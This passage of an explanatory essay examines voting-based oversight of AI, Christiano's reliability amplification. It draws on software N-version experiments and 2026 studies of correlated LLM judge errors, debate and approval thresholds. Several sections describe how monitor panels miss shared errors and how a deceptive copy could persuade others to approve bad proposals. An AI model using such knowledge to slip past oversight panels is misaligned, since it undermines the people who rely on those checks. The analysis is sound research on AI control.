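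Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution on its own clearly could not work. Interest also seems to have faded. A commenter who searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" found a single passing mention in three years. Even if a successor worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that a trained model inherits from its human overseer, not any weaknesses that the training process adds.

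### Where random failures would come from

A comment under the 2016 post on reliability amplification questions whether the random lapses Christiano describes exist. The commenter notes that voting makes things worse on questions where the agent is very likely to fail, and accepts that these belong to security amplification. But the commenter asks how a failure could arise that doesn't depend on the question, since they would expect an agent to turn against its user in response to something it has read. If the agent is given only inputs too small to have this effect, it should never fail, and reliability amplification would be unnecessary.

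The commenter also asks whether reliability amplification would be unnecessary if training could guarantee good behaviour on every input. It would be unnecessary under Christiano's definition, because every policy drawn would then be benign.

A shorter comment similarly argues that combining three identical agents isn't useful. Christiano agrees and notes that, by his definition, a benign policy must be benign on all inputs. This settles which failures the method is meant for, but not what causes them.

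Human overseers get tired, drunk, angry or ill, but most of these lapses have little to do with the question in front of them, so a vote can correct many of them. Shared errors are a much more serious problem for AI models. If a trained model always gives the same answer to the same input, its chance of error ε(x) is either 0 or 1 on every question, and a vote among its copies changes nothing. Models usually choose their words partly at random, which makes some failures occasional, but Li and Hai found that repeated answers from one model still shared nearly all their errors. Much of the variation that voting needs would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as different wordings, different models or different training runs.

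Christiano's post on security amplification, published six days after the one on reliability, suggests another source of random failures. When a group breaks up inputs and acts at random, a dangerous phrase can still appear, but unpredictably, and in a long enough computation it will probably appear somewhere. Because the group's behavior makes these remaining failures random, a vote can remove them.

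## Measured error overlap among people and AI models

Only measurement can show how often overseers make the same mistakes. Software engineers took up the question in the 1980s because some hoped to make critical systems safer by having several people write the same program.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming dates from the late 1970s. Several programmers separately write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Airbus used two separately written programs in the slat and flap control of its A310 airliner. If programmers make independent mistakes, three mediocre programs together can be more reliable than one very good one.

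Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

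The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from independent failures. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. When one program failed, another program picked at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.05% if failures were independent.

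Voting still helped a good deal. In Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the average failure rate is 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs that vote. The published counts of simultaneous failures allow the same calculation for larger groups:

| Programs voting | Failures per million inputs | Failures per million if independent |
|---|---|---|
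| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 3 | 37 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 2.7 | less than 0.0001 |
| All 27 | 0 | practically 0 |

Voting among three programs cut failures 19-fold, but it would have cut them more than 600-fold if the programs' mistakes had been independent. A vote among all 27 would have got every input right, because no more than eight programs ever failed on the same input.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Faults found in only one program were often careless mistakes. One programmer typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, and another forgot to set a result in one branch of a function. Shared faults tended to come from misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers.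 More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, overlooking 180 degrees. One of those programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another did.

Failures overlapped even among programmers with different backgrounds. Each shared fault involved programs from both universities, which were about 3,000 miles apart. The failures of one participant with more than ten years of professional experience overlapped with those of a student who had none.

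Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA experiment had since used such a process for 20 programs, and its results also contradicted independence. In that experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.006 for one program to 0.0002 for three, but independent failures would have given at most about 0.0001. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the way people develop software would do little to reduce overlapping failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that the question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program.

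### Double-checking, and copies of one person

Hospitals often ask a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. This differs from a vote because the second nurse usually sees what the first has done and may go along with it.

Suppose two nurses would each miss one mistake in five when working alone. If they check independently, only one mistake in 25 gets past both, but if the second always trusts the first, one in five still gets through.

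Two nurses are different people, as Knight and Leveson's programmers were, whereas Christiano's scheme uses copies of one overseer. Copies would probably share more errors, because they have the same beliefs, habits and gaps in knowledge and differ only in their momentary lapses. If all 27 programs had come from copies of a programmer who trusted cosines, most of them might have contained that fault, and a vote would have kept it. But if one copy had typed the wrong index, the others would probably have typed the right one. The urge to watch the world burn, which strikes Christiano's imagined person one day in a million, is also a momentary lapse.

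Nobody can copy a person to check this, but AI models are easy to copy, and researchers have measured how much errors overlap between different models and between repeated answers from one model.

### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers the same 1,000 questions, each about whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli took their most common answer as the right one. The questions ranged from ones nearly everybody answered alike to ones that divided people.

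The best single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time, and a majority vote among all nine models, 72.0%. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates on questions of similar difficulty but made their errors independently. That panel was right about 94% of the time.

The nine models were worth 2.18 independent voters by the formula for the effective number of votes. Five of them would have been worth 1.96 on average, so the other four added only 0.22. For six of the nine models, leaving out that model alone raised the panel's accuracy.

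All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. As a result, unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.98% if the errors had been independent.

Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same developer and 0.39 when they didn't. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than all nine models together, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

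Kohli also reworded the question, reversed the order of the answers, and made the models' output more random. The effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. But every model received the same change, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each voter saw a different wording. That would be closer to the remedy Meyerson and colleagues suggest for long tasks.

The panel did worse than its best member on three further tests. In the last test, the models chose the better of two responses, and the labels didn't depend on a crowd's opinion. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, and the nine models were worth 1.99 independent votes. These results don't quite justify trusting one model, because someone has to know the right answers to many questions to tell which model is best.

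### How people compare on the same questions

Kohli also estimated the effective number of votes for people, using three sets of questions. In the second set, people answer the same question as in the first about a different collection of sentences, and in the third, they choose which of two explanations better fits a situation.

| Set of questions | Nine models | Ten people | Limit for models | Limit for people |
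|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 2.18 | 5.79 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 2.35 | 4.78 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Choice of explanation | 2.48 | 4.03 | 3.0 | 6 |

(The limits are the values that the same formula gives for an unlimited number of voters with the same average correlation.)

Kohli calculated the figures for people by drawing ten answers at random for each question, according to how the hundred people had voted, and then applying the formula used for the models. The figures therefore don't follow the same ten people from question to question. Drawing nine answers instead of ten would lower the figures only slightly, to about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9.

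The comparison also favours people because it defines the right answer as whatever most of the hundred people said, so a large enough crowd is right by definition and has no error floor. If the crowd shares a misconception, the method scores it as correct and scores any model that avoids it as wrong. People are probably more varied voters than these models, but the measured gap of about a factor of two is likely too large.

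### Asking one model several times

Li and Hai measured both kinds of overlap. Their 28 models approved or rejected 1,557 items, which were factual claims, worked solutions to maths problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged every item once without randomness and three times with moderate randomness, for a total of 174,384 votes.

Between downloadable models from different families, the correlation ρ of the hidden scores in the one-factor model averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Kohli's 0.39 is a correlation between the errors themselves, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.59. The two studies therefore agree closely, even though they used different tasks and mostly different models.

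Repeated answers from one model overlapped far more, with a median ρ of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Li and Hai score a group by its loss, which is the share of good items it rejects plus a weighted share of the bad items it accepts. Taking the majority of three answers from one model reduced the loss by 0.001 on average, which is small next to the typical loss of about 0.6 for committees in the study.

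Adding different models helped more. When committees grew from 3 models to 25, their loss fell by 11% to 21% on three of the four tasks. It rose slightly on the maths solutions, where many of the smaller models performed close to chance.

Copies of the same model overlapped almost totally partly because they had to answer with a single word, which leaves little room for random variation. Li and Hai also ran a small test in which five models reasoned about 200 factual claims before giving a verdict. The correlation between answers from the same model fell from 1.00 to 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.98. The correlation between different models that reasoned first was only 0.38 on the same kind of claim. If this holds more widely, asking a different model is a much better check than asking the same model again.

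### When voting makes answers worse

Self-consistency is a standard technique that samples one model repeatedly and takes the most common answer. It raises accuracy on many tests, so people often treat it as a safe improvement.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting among a model's repeated answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. A vote among 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

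Yet average accuracy rose slightly in the experiment, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains from voting were larger than the losses, though rarer. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a model chooses the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, 64 votes reduce its chance of being right to about 3%, a loss of 27 percentage points. If it chooses the right answer 45% of the time and the most common wrong answer 30% of the time, the same number of votes raises its chance to about 90%, a gain of 45 points.

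The damage therefore may not show up in average accuracy. A tree of consultations that tolerates no errors gains little from an overseer that becomes almost certainly right on some questions and almost certainly wrong on more of them.

These were weak models answering very hard questions, and Llama scored barely above the 25% it would get by guessing. Stronger models make fewer errors but may repeat them just as consistently. Bahuguna cites a study of financial questions in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about 90% of the time. The researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning, and 60% of the errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across the versions. More than three quarters of those errors were identical in every version, so nearly half of all errors persisted through every rewording. The two models also shared these persistent errors 3.5 times as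 often as they would if their errors were independent. This is discouraging for any plan that relies on rewording questions to turn a consistent failure into an occasional one.

A model's repeated answers to a question may coincide only because the question has a popular wrong answer, or the answers may be correlated for some other reason. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They collected several batches of answers to each question. For each batch in which the majority was wrong, they used the other batches to estimate how often the model gives each wrong answer. They then simulated independent votes with those frequencies and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement.

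The simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement for five downloadable models. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on competition maths problems. The GPT-4.1 answers came from an earlier project with a different procedure, so Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or the procedure caused the difference.

Repeated answers from one model thus behave much like independent draws with a failure rate ε(x) that depends on the question x. A vote among them fails when the answer the model gives most often is wrong.

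### Reasoning modes

Many current models reason at length before they answer, which makes them more accurate but also seems to make their remaining errors more alike.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the model Qwen3. Users can switch Qwen3's reasoning mode on or off, so the comparison holds everything else about the model fixed. Each version answered every question in five tests eight times, and Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched.

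| Test | Model size (parameters) | Wrong answers that match, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition maths | 8 billion | 38% | 51% |
| MATH-500, competition maths | 32 billion | 30% | 49% |
| AMC, competition maths | 8 billion | 22% | 25% |
| AMC, competition maths | 32 billion | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 8 billion | 65% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 32 billion | 61% | 74% |

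Matches became more common in all ten comparisons, including the four not shown here. Because the reasoning mode fails on fewer questions, Althoubi repeated the analysis using only questions that each mode had failed at least twice. Nine comparisons had enough such questions, and matches became more common in all nine.

Voting is less reliable when voters make the same errors. A right answer with a minority of the votes can still win if the other votes are scattered among different wrong answers, but it can lose if most of them go to the same one.

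Reasoning also meant that this could happen on fewer questions, because the share that a model got right less than half the time fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. Among the eight models in the study, a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, both for the models that reasoned and for those that didn't.

This seems to conflict with Li and Hai's finding that a model's errors overlapped less between samples when it reasoned, but the two studies measured different kinds of overlap. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so Li and Hai could only measure whether two samples fail on the same item. Althoubi measured whether two samples that both fail also give the same wrong answer. The baselines also differed, because Li and Hai compared reasoning with one-word replies, while Althoubi's Qwen3 could still write out some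 working with its reasoning mode off.

Bahuguna found that by the time a small model had written out its reasoning and reached the answer, it typically gave odds of at least 780 million to one for the letter it chose over any other, even when that answer disagreed with the majority. The reasoning had apparently already determined the answer, so nearly all the chance variation between samples came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. This source of variation is absent when a model replies with one word.

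In Kohli's experiment, step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.94, so it did not make the different models less alike. The panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

### Slips and misjudgements

By contrast, two copies of one small model never failed on the same step in a 10,000-step test on the million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

The most likely reason is that the puzzle and the judging tasks lead to different kinds of mistake. Some mistakes are slips, where someone knows what to do but does something else, such as misreading a number or typing the wrong letter. Slips depend on chance, so another copy will often avoid them. Other mistakes are misjudgements, where someone does what they meant to do but believes something false. These depend on knowledge and habits of thought, which copies share and different people or models partly share.

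In the puzzle, each call to the model included the strategy and the position of the disks, so the model could go wrong only through a slip in applying the strategy. The judging tasks provided no strategy. A model had to decide whether a claim followed from the evidence or which explanation of a chemical reaction was right, and its wrong answers often reflected what it had learned.

Knight and Leveson's examples fit this fairly well. Only one programmer typed the wrong index, while four made the mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves.

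The distinction isn't always clear, because some situations make everyone prone to the same slip. Examples are the misread peg at step 10,241 of the puzzle and the miscounted rows in Checkers Jumping, where the models also had the full strategy.

Difficulty may also explain part of the contrast. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong in the puzzle, while single models were wrong on roughly a third of Kohli's sentence pairs. A fair test would compare how often one model's slips and misjudgements recur when both occur at the same rate, but none of these studies did that.

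For a tree of consultations, the contrast suggests that voting will help most near the bottom, where a copy applies a clear rule to a small piece of material. If the instructions say exactly which log entries count as suspicious, most errors will probably be slips. Copies higher up have to decide how to divide a question and how much weight to give each subanswer, and they are more likely to make the same mistakes. Splitting the work more finely may turn some judgements into routine steps, but a copy still has to judge which steps to take.

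### Error rates far above one in a million

Christiano's proposal is about failures as rare as one in a million. The models in these experiments failed far more often, from about 5% of the time on the easier tests to almost 75% for Llama on GPQA Diamond. A one-in-a-million failure would almost certainly not have appeared in Kohli's 1,000 sentence pairs. The measurements show how models share common mistakes, which may be quite different from how they share very rare ones.

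Knight and Leveson's programs come closest, with an average of 702 failures in a million inputs. Six programs never failed. The most reliable of the rest failed on only two inputs, and a program from the other university failed on both. A single case proves little, but it shows that two programs can share even a very rare failure.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems require. In commercial aviation, the usual limit for critical systems is one failure in a billion hours of operation. They also consider the non-experimental arguments for independence and find them too weak to support it as an axiom.

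## Disagreement as a signal for further checking

Copies of an overseer share some of their errors, and nobody can be sure how many, so it is hard to know how far to trust a vote count. Disagreement is easier to interpret because if a question has one right answer and two copies answer it differently, at least one must be wrong, whatever caused the error.

Two copies can reveal an error this way but can't correct it, because nothing shows which copy is wrong. Correcting it takes a third vote or a better judge. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik assume that an agent that fails always leaves its answer blank. If that were true, two copies would usually be enough, because the blank would show which copy failed and the group could use the other answer.

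### What to do when two copies disagree

Suppose each copy errs independently 1% of the time and there is only one wrong answer. Two copies then disagree on 1.98% of questions and agree on the wrong answer on 0.01%. After a disagreement, the group can ask more copies, turn to a slower but more reliable overseer, or decline to act. The table assumes that the slower overseer errs 0.1% of the time and counts each use of it as ten consultations.

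| After a disagreement | Average cost in consultations | Wrong answers | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a third copy | 2.02 | 0.030% | 0 |
| Ask more copies until one answer leads by two | 2.04 | 0.010% | 0 |
| Ask the slower overseer | 2.20 | 0.012% | 0 |
| Decline to act | 2 | 0.010% | 1.98% |

Every row includes the 0.01% of questions on which both copies make the same mistake, because their agreement triggers no further check. Declining takes the least computation, but in a tree of a million questions it would leave about 20,000 unanswered, and the copies that needed those answers would have to do without them. Declining works better for an overseer that approves actions, as long as doing nothing is safe.

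The calculation behind these figures, which favors asking copies until one answer leads by two, assumes that copies are as reliable on disputed questions as on others, but disputed questions are usually harder. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different developers debate 1,754 questions. The models ended with a two-to-one split on 39% of the questions, and the dissenter was right in a quarter of those cases.

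Asking the same model again often doesn't help. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took the majority vote among 16 answers to each competition maths problem, then collected eight more answers. They overrode the vote if at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer. When the vote was wrong, eight more answers from the same model overrode it only 4.5% of the time and confirmed it 31% of the time. In most cases, too few of the eight agreed on any answer.

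Choosing among the existing answers also has limits. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, the right answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of the wrong votes. In a study by He and colleagues, a language model read the debates and ruled on the split votes, but it overturned so many right majorities that overall accuracy fell. A simple statistical classifier did better, using signs such as whether the dissenter held its position and brought new arguments. Of its overrides that changed whether the answer was right, 81% were corrections. But He and colleagues tuned the classifier's cut-off separately for each test to maximise the gain, which probably inflates this result.

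Ma and Zhang had more success with a different kind of evidence: the model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and a computer ran them. Requiring at least six programs to agree on a new answer corrected 2.6 votes per hundred questions and made no correct vote wrong.

A stronger model corrected up to nine votes per hundred, but no combination of two models clearly beat the stronger one alone. Using a stronger overseer for only some cases therefore makes sense mainly when using it for all of them costs too much. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a cascade in which weaker judges decide most cases and pass low-confidence ones to stronger judges.

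A cascade cannot catch the cheaper judge's confident errors. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had at least 90% confidence in 1,306 of its verdicts on RewardBench, a test of judging AI responses. Only 46 of these verdicts were wrong, but they made up 41% of the model's errors on the test.

### Approval thresholds and what mistakes cost

An overseer that approves actions can accept a dangerous action or reject a safe one, and the number of approvals a group requires determines how often it makes each mistake. Suppose each of five copies of the overseer independently misjudges 10% of dangerous actions and 10% of safe ones.

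| Approvals required | Dangerous actions accepted | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one approves) | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.001% | 41% |

Adding copies makes an action more likely to be approved if one approval is enough, and more likely to be rejected if one rejection is enough. With 50 copies, at least one approves a dangerous action 99.5% of the time, and at least one rejects a safe action just as often.

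The loss that Li and Hai use to score groups can also guide the choice of threshold. For an overseer that approves actions, it is:

share of safe actions rejected + κ × share of dangerous actions accepted.

The weight κ is the number of dangerous actions per safe one, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept a dangerous action than to reject a safe one. If one action in a hundred is dangerous and accepting it is 5,000 times as bad as rejecting a safe action, κ is about 50. With the five copies above, the loss is then 0.44 under majority voting, 0.41 under unanimity, and 0.10 if four copies must approve. Requiring four approvals is best for any κ between 9 and 729, and unanimity is best above 729.

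Li and Hai tried this on the votes of their 28 language models, with values of κ from a quarter to four, and measured the loss on items they had not used to choose the thresholds. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 under majority voting. Choosing the threshold by the loss each mistake causes, as if errors were independent, reduced it to 52.50. Also taking shared errors into account reduced it to 50.77, about 16% below majority voting. Modelling shared errors accounted for 18% of the total reduction.

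The gain would probably be larger for an overseer guarding against disasters, because majority voting does worse as κ moves away from one. But Li and Hai estimate that with κ at one, shared errors would keep the loss at 68% to 94% of a single model's, depending on the task, even with unlimited votes and the best threshold.

A strict rule can't screen out errors that all the copies share, so requiring the last approval may do more harm than good. Suppose each of five copies misjudges 10% of actions overall, and 1% of dangerous actions fool all five. Requiring five approvals instead of four reduces the share of dangerous actions let through only from 1.03% to 1.00%, but raises the share of safe actions rejected from 8% to 41%.

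### Agreement on a wrong answer

Checking only after a disagreement misses every error on which the copies agree. Suppose two copies each fail on 1% of questions and share one in five of those failures. They agree on a wrong answer on 0.21% of questions, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent, and they disagree on 1.6% rather than 1.98%. Judged by its disagreement rate, the pair would seem more reliable than an independent pair, although it makes about twenty times as many undetected mistakes.

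*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes ten cases in which an AI agent committed to an action too early. Two AI judges passed all ten, but the test's own scoring failed them, so comparing the two judges would have caught none of the errors. Varied panels can also agree on wrong answers. Kohli's nine models were wrong on 9% of the questions they answered unanimously.

Agreement is the weakest evidence that an answer is right when the matching answers come from a single line of reasoning. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, repeatedly interrupted a model while it worked on maths problems and asked for its current answer. When three answers in a row first matched, the shared answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the answer the model gave after finishing its reasoning. A second opinion should therefore come from a copy of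 the model that starts the problem from scratch.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to catch false agreement by asking for probabilities as well as answers. Three models discuss a multiple-choice question over four rounds, and each gives a probability for every option. The system averages these and keeps the options above a cut-off, which is set using questions with known answers so that the right option is kept about 95% of the time. If one option remains, the system acts on it, and if several remain, it passes the question to a person.

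On 4,158 exam questions in eight subjects, the models ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer 586 times. This happened on almost a quarter of the questions where they had first disagreed. The system flagged 82% of the wrong agreements, but also 32% of the right ones, so a person would review more than two right answers for every wrong one caught. About 4% of the unanimous answers it did not flag were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

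The results varied widely by subject. In law, the system passed 94% of questions to a person, while in maths it flagged only 11% of the wrong agreements. A much simpler rule, which acts only if the highest average probability is at least 95%, did almost as well overall.

### Where to spend a limited number of checks

If checking every answer takes too many resources, the obvious ones to check are those where the vote was close. In November 2026, Krishnamaneni calculated when checking close votes is the right choice. The calculation adds a verifier to the nine agents described earlier. Each agent errs 20% of the time, except in the one case in ten where a shared failure, such as bad evidence, misleads them and each errs 80% of the time. The verifier errs 2% of the time and can replace the majority's verdict.

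Checking every case decided by a 5–4 or 6–3 vote, about a quarter of all cases, lowers the error rate from 11.57% to 7.93%. Checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.06%.

The order reverses if agents err 90% of the time during a shared failure. Checking close votes then leaves an error rate of 9.98%, which is worse than the 9.41% from random checks. Checking the cases where a check helps most, starting with unanimous votes, lowers it to 6.73%. The reason becomes clear from how often the majority is wrong at each margin, which follows from the model's formulas:

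| Vote | Majority wrong, if shared failures mislead 80% of agents | If they mislead 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In ordinary cases, nine agents who are each right 80% of the time seldom all agree. If shared failures mislead nearly all the agents, a unanimous vote is often a sign of a shared failure.

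These results were computed rather than observed in the field. The reversal depends on how badly shared failures mislead the agents, which an outsider can't determine from the votes. Krishnamaneni suggests that teams with access to trusted answers sample cases at every vote margin and measure how often the majority and the verifier err. An overseer doing this would check some unanimous verdicts from the start.

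The verifier also has to be less vulnerable to the shared failure than the agents are. If the verifier is always wrong when a shared failure occurs, and shared failures mislead 80% of agents, checking every case raises the error rate from 11.57% to 11.80%. Checking only 5–4 votes still lowers the error rate to 10.39%.

### Comparing free-form answers

Yes-or-no answers from two copies can be compared directly, but written answers need a program, a person or another model to compare them. For mathematical answers, a program can do much of the comparison. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) removes differences in formatting, compares numbers within a tolerance and lists element by element, and finally tests whether two formulas are algebraically equivalent.

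The result of a vote can depend on whether the wrong answers agree with one another. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) consider 20 answers, of which eight are right and match one another. Taking the most common answer among nine drawn at random gives the right answer 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong answers all differ, but only 20.5% of the time if they all agree.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a comparer can split answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that differ in meaning. Splitting triggers unnecessary checks and can divide the votes for the right answer. Merging is worse for an overseer that relies on disagreement to decide what to check, because it hides the disagreement.

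Comparers differ in which way they lean:

- In *Fyan* (2026), a model that compared mathematical statements with their formal versions missed 75 of 206 real mismatches and raised no false alarms.
- In *VisualNeedle* (2026), people checked an automatic grader's verdicts on 1,800 answers. It had wrongly accepted 61 and wrongly rejected three.
- In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a grader of medical answers leaned the other way. A person disagreed with one of 100 acceptances and six of 100 rejections.

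A comparer's mistakes can easily cause more errors than the copies' shared mistakes do. If it misses 36% of mismatches, as in *Fyan*, then on 0.72% of questions, two copies that each err 1% of the time will differ but seem to agree. Picking either answer in those cases is wrong half the time, which adds errors on 0.36% of questions, 36 times as many as the copies make by agreeing on a wrong answer.

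Even a perfect comparer tests only whether answers mean the same thing, not whether they are true. If every copy makes the same false claim, the comparer will put the answers in one group, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that the model will then look confident. A difference between answers also doesn't always indicate an error, since a question can have many good answers.

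### Discussion before the vote

The discussion in Christiano's scheme is meant to help the copies choose well, but it can also spread one copy's mistake to the others.

To measure the benefit of discussion, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a small model with a plain vote on the copies' first answers, averaging accuracy over seven tests.

| Model | One copy | Best form of debate | Plain vote |
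|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Much of the gap for Qwen came from arithmetic, where the plain vote scored 99% and no form of debate exceeded 84%. On medical exam questions, Qwen did slightly better with debate.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. An agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's tally, and adds one to the tally of each answer it hears. Suppose five agents each start with a tally of six for the right answer and four for a wrong one. In the next round, an agent hears an average of three right answers and two wrong ones. Its tallies become nine and six, so the right answer still has a 60% share. Individual debates move toward or away from the right answer, but on average the agents' belief in it stays the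 same.

This model leaves out the main reason for discussion, which is that a good argument might persuade more than a bad one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside a theory by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats voting. The disagreement between the two is therefore about whether agents can tell good arguments from bad ones.

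Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that arguments influence agents. In one of three small models, another agent's reasoning had more than twice the effect of its bare answer. But this influence moved agents toward the truth only slightly more often than away from it. Debate among three copies of the same model raised accuracy over a plain vote by about one percentage point for two models. For the third, the gain was half a point and uncertain.

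The loss of independence was much larger. Batra and colleagues compared debate with having the copies reconsider their answers alone for the same number of rounds. The share of questions with unanimous wrong answers was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher with debate. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they worked alone. Debate would therefore remove most of the warnings that an overseer gets from disagreement.

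An agent with the right answer is especially likely to give it up when outnumbered. In one debate setup in *SLMJury* (2026), wrong peers swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of the cases where the agents initially disagreed.

As a rough calculation for Christiano's scheme, suppose discussion improves the good copies' judgement, so that they approve 90% of good proposals instead of 80%, and 10% of bad ones instead of 20%. The chance that a lone bad copy wins then falls from 18% to 8%. But if the bad copy can persuade both of the others more than about 11% of the time, the group would do better without discussion. None of these experiments measured how often a copy that was trying to deceive the others could persuade them.

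We also learn little from them about plans and other open-ended work, where discussion can help most. Choi and colleagues included one such task, summarising news articles, and the scores barely changed over three rounds.

A group can avoid some of the damage by having each copy answer alone, recording the votes, and holding a discussion only if the answers differ. The first votes then remain as evidence, and a persuasive mistake can't spread to questions on which the copies already agreed. Copies that took no part in the discussion could judge the result. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) also proposes giving each member different evidence, so that members have something to learn from one another.

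## Alternating reliability steps with capability steps and training

Voting makes a group more reliable but less capable, because discussion takes time. Capability amplification does the reverse. Christiano's plan alternates the two, and it succeeds only if the system ends up both more reliable and more capable.

### How much capability a vote may cost

Christiano describes the trade with four numbers. A capability step adds Δ′ units of capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′. A reliability step costs Δ units of capability and divides the failure rate by R. His condition for the plan to work is

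Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

To derive it, take a cycle with c capability steps and v reliability steps. Gains and losses of capability add up, so the cycle changes capability by cΔ′ − vΔ. Changes in the failure rate multiply, so the failure rate falls if R^v is greater than R′^c, or equivalently if v log R > c log R′. The system therefore improves on both counts if

log R′/log R < v/c < Δ′/Δ.

Some ratio v/c satisfies this whenever the left side is smaller than the right, and rearranging that inequality gives Christiano's condition.

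Suppose a capability step gains one unit of capability and multiplies the failure rate by 100, while a reliability step loses Δ units and divides the failure rate by 1,000. The base-10 logarithms of these factors are 2 and 3, so some mix of steps can gain capability without raising the failure rate if Δ/3 < 1/2, or Δ < 1.5. If Δ is 1.2, four capability steps and three reliability steps gain 0.4 units in total and cut the failure rate tenfold, whereas strict alternation would lose 0.2 units with every pair of steps. If Δ is 2, no mix works. For example, three capability steps and two reliability steps would leave the failure rate unchanged but lose one unit.

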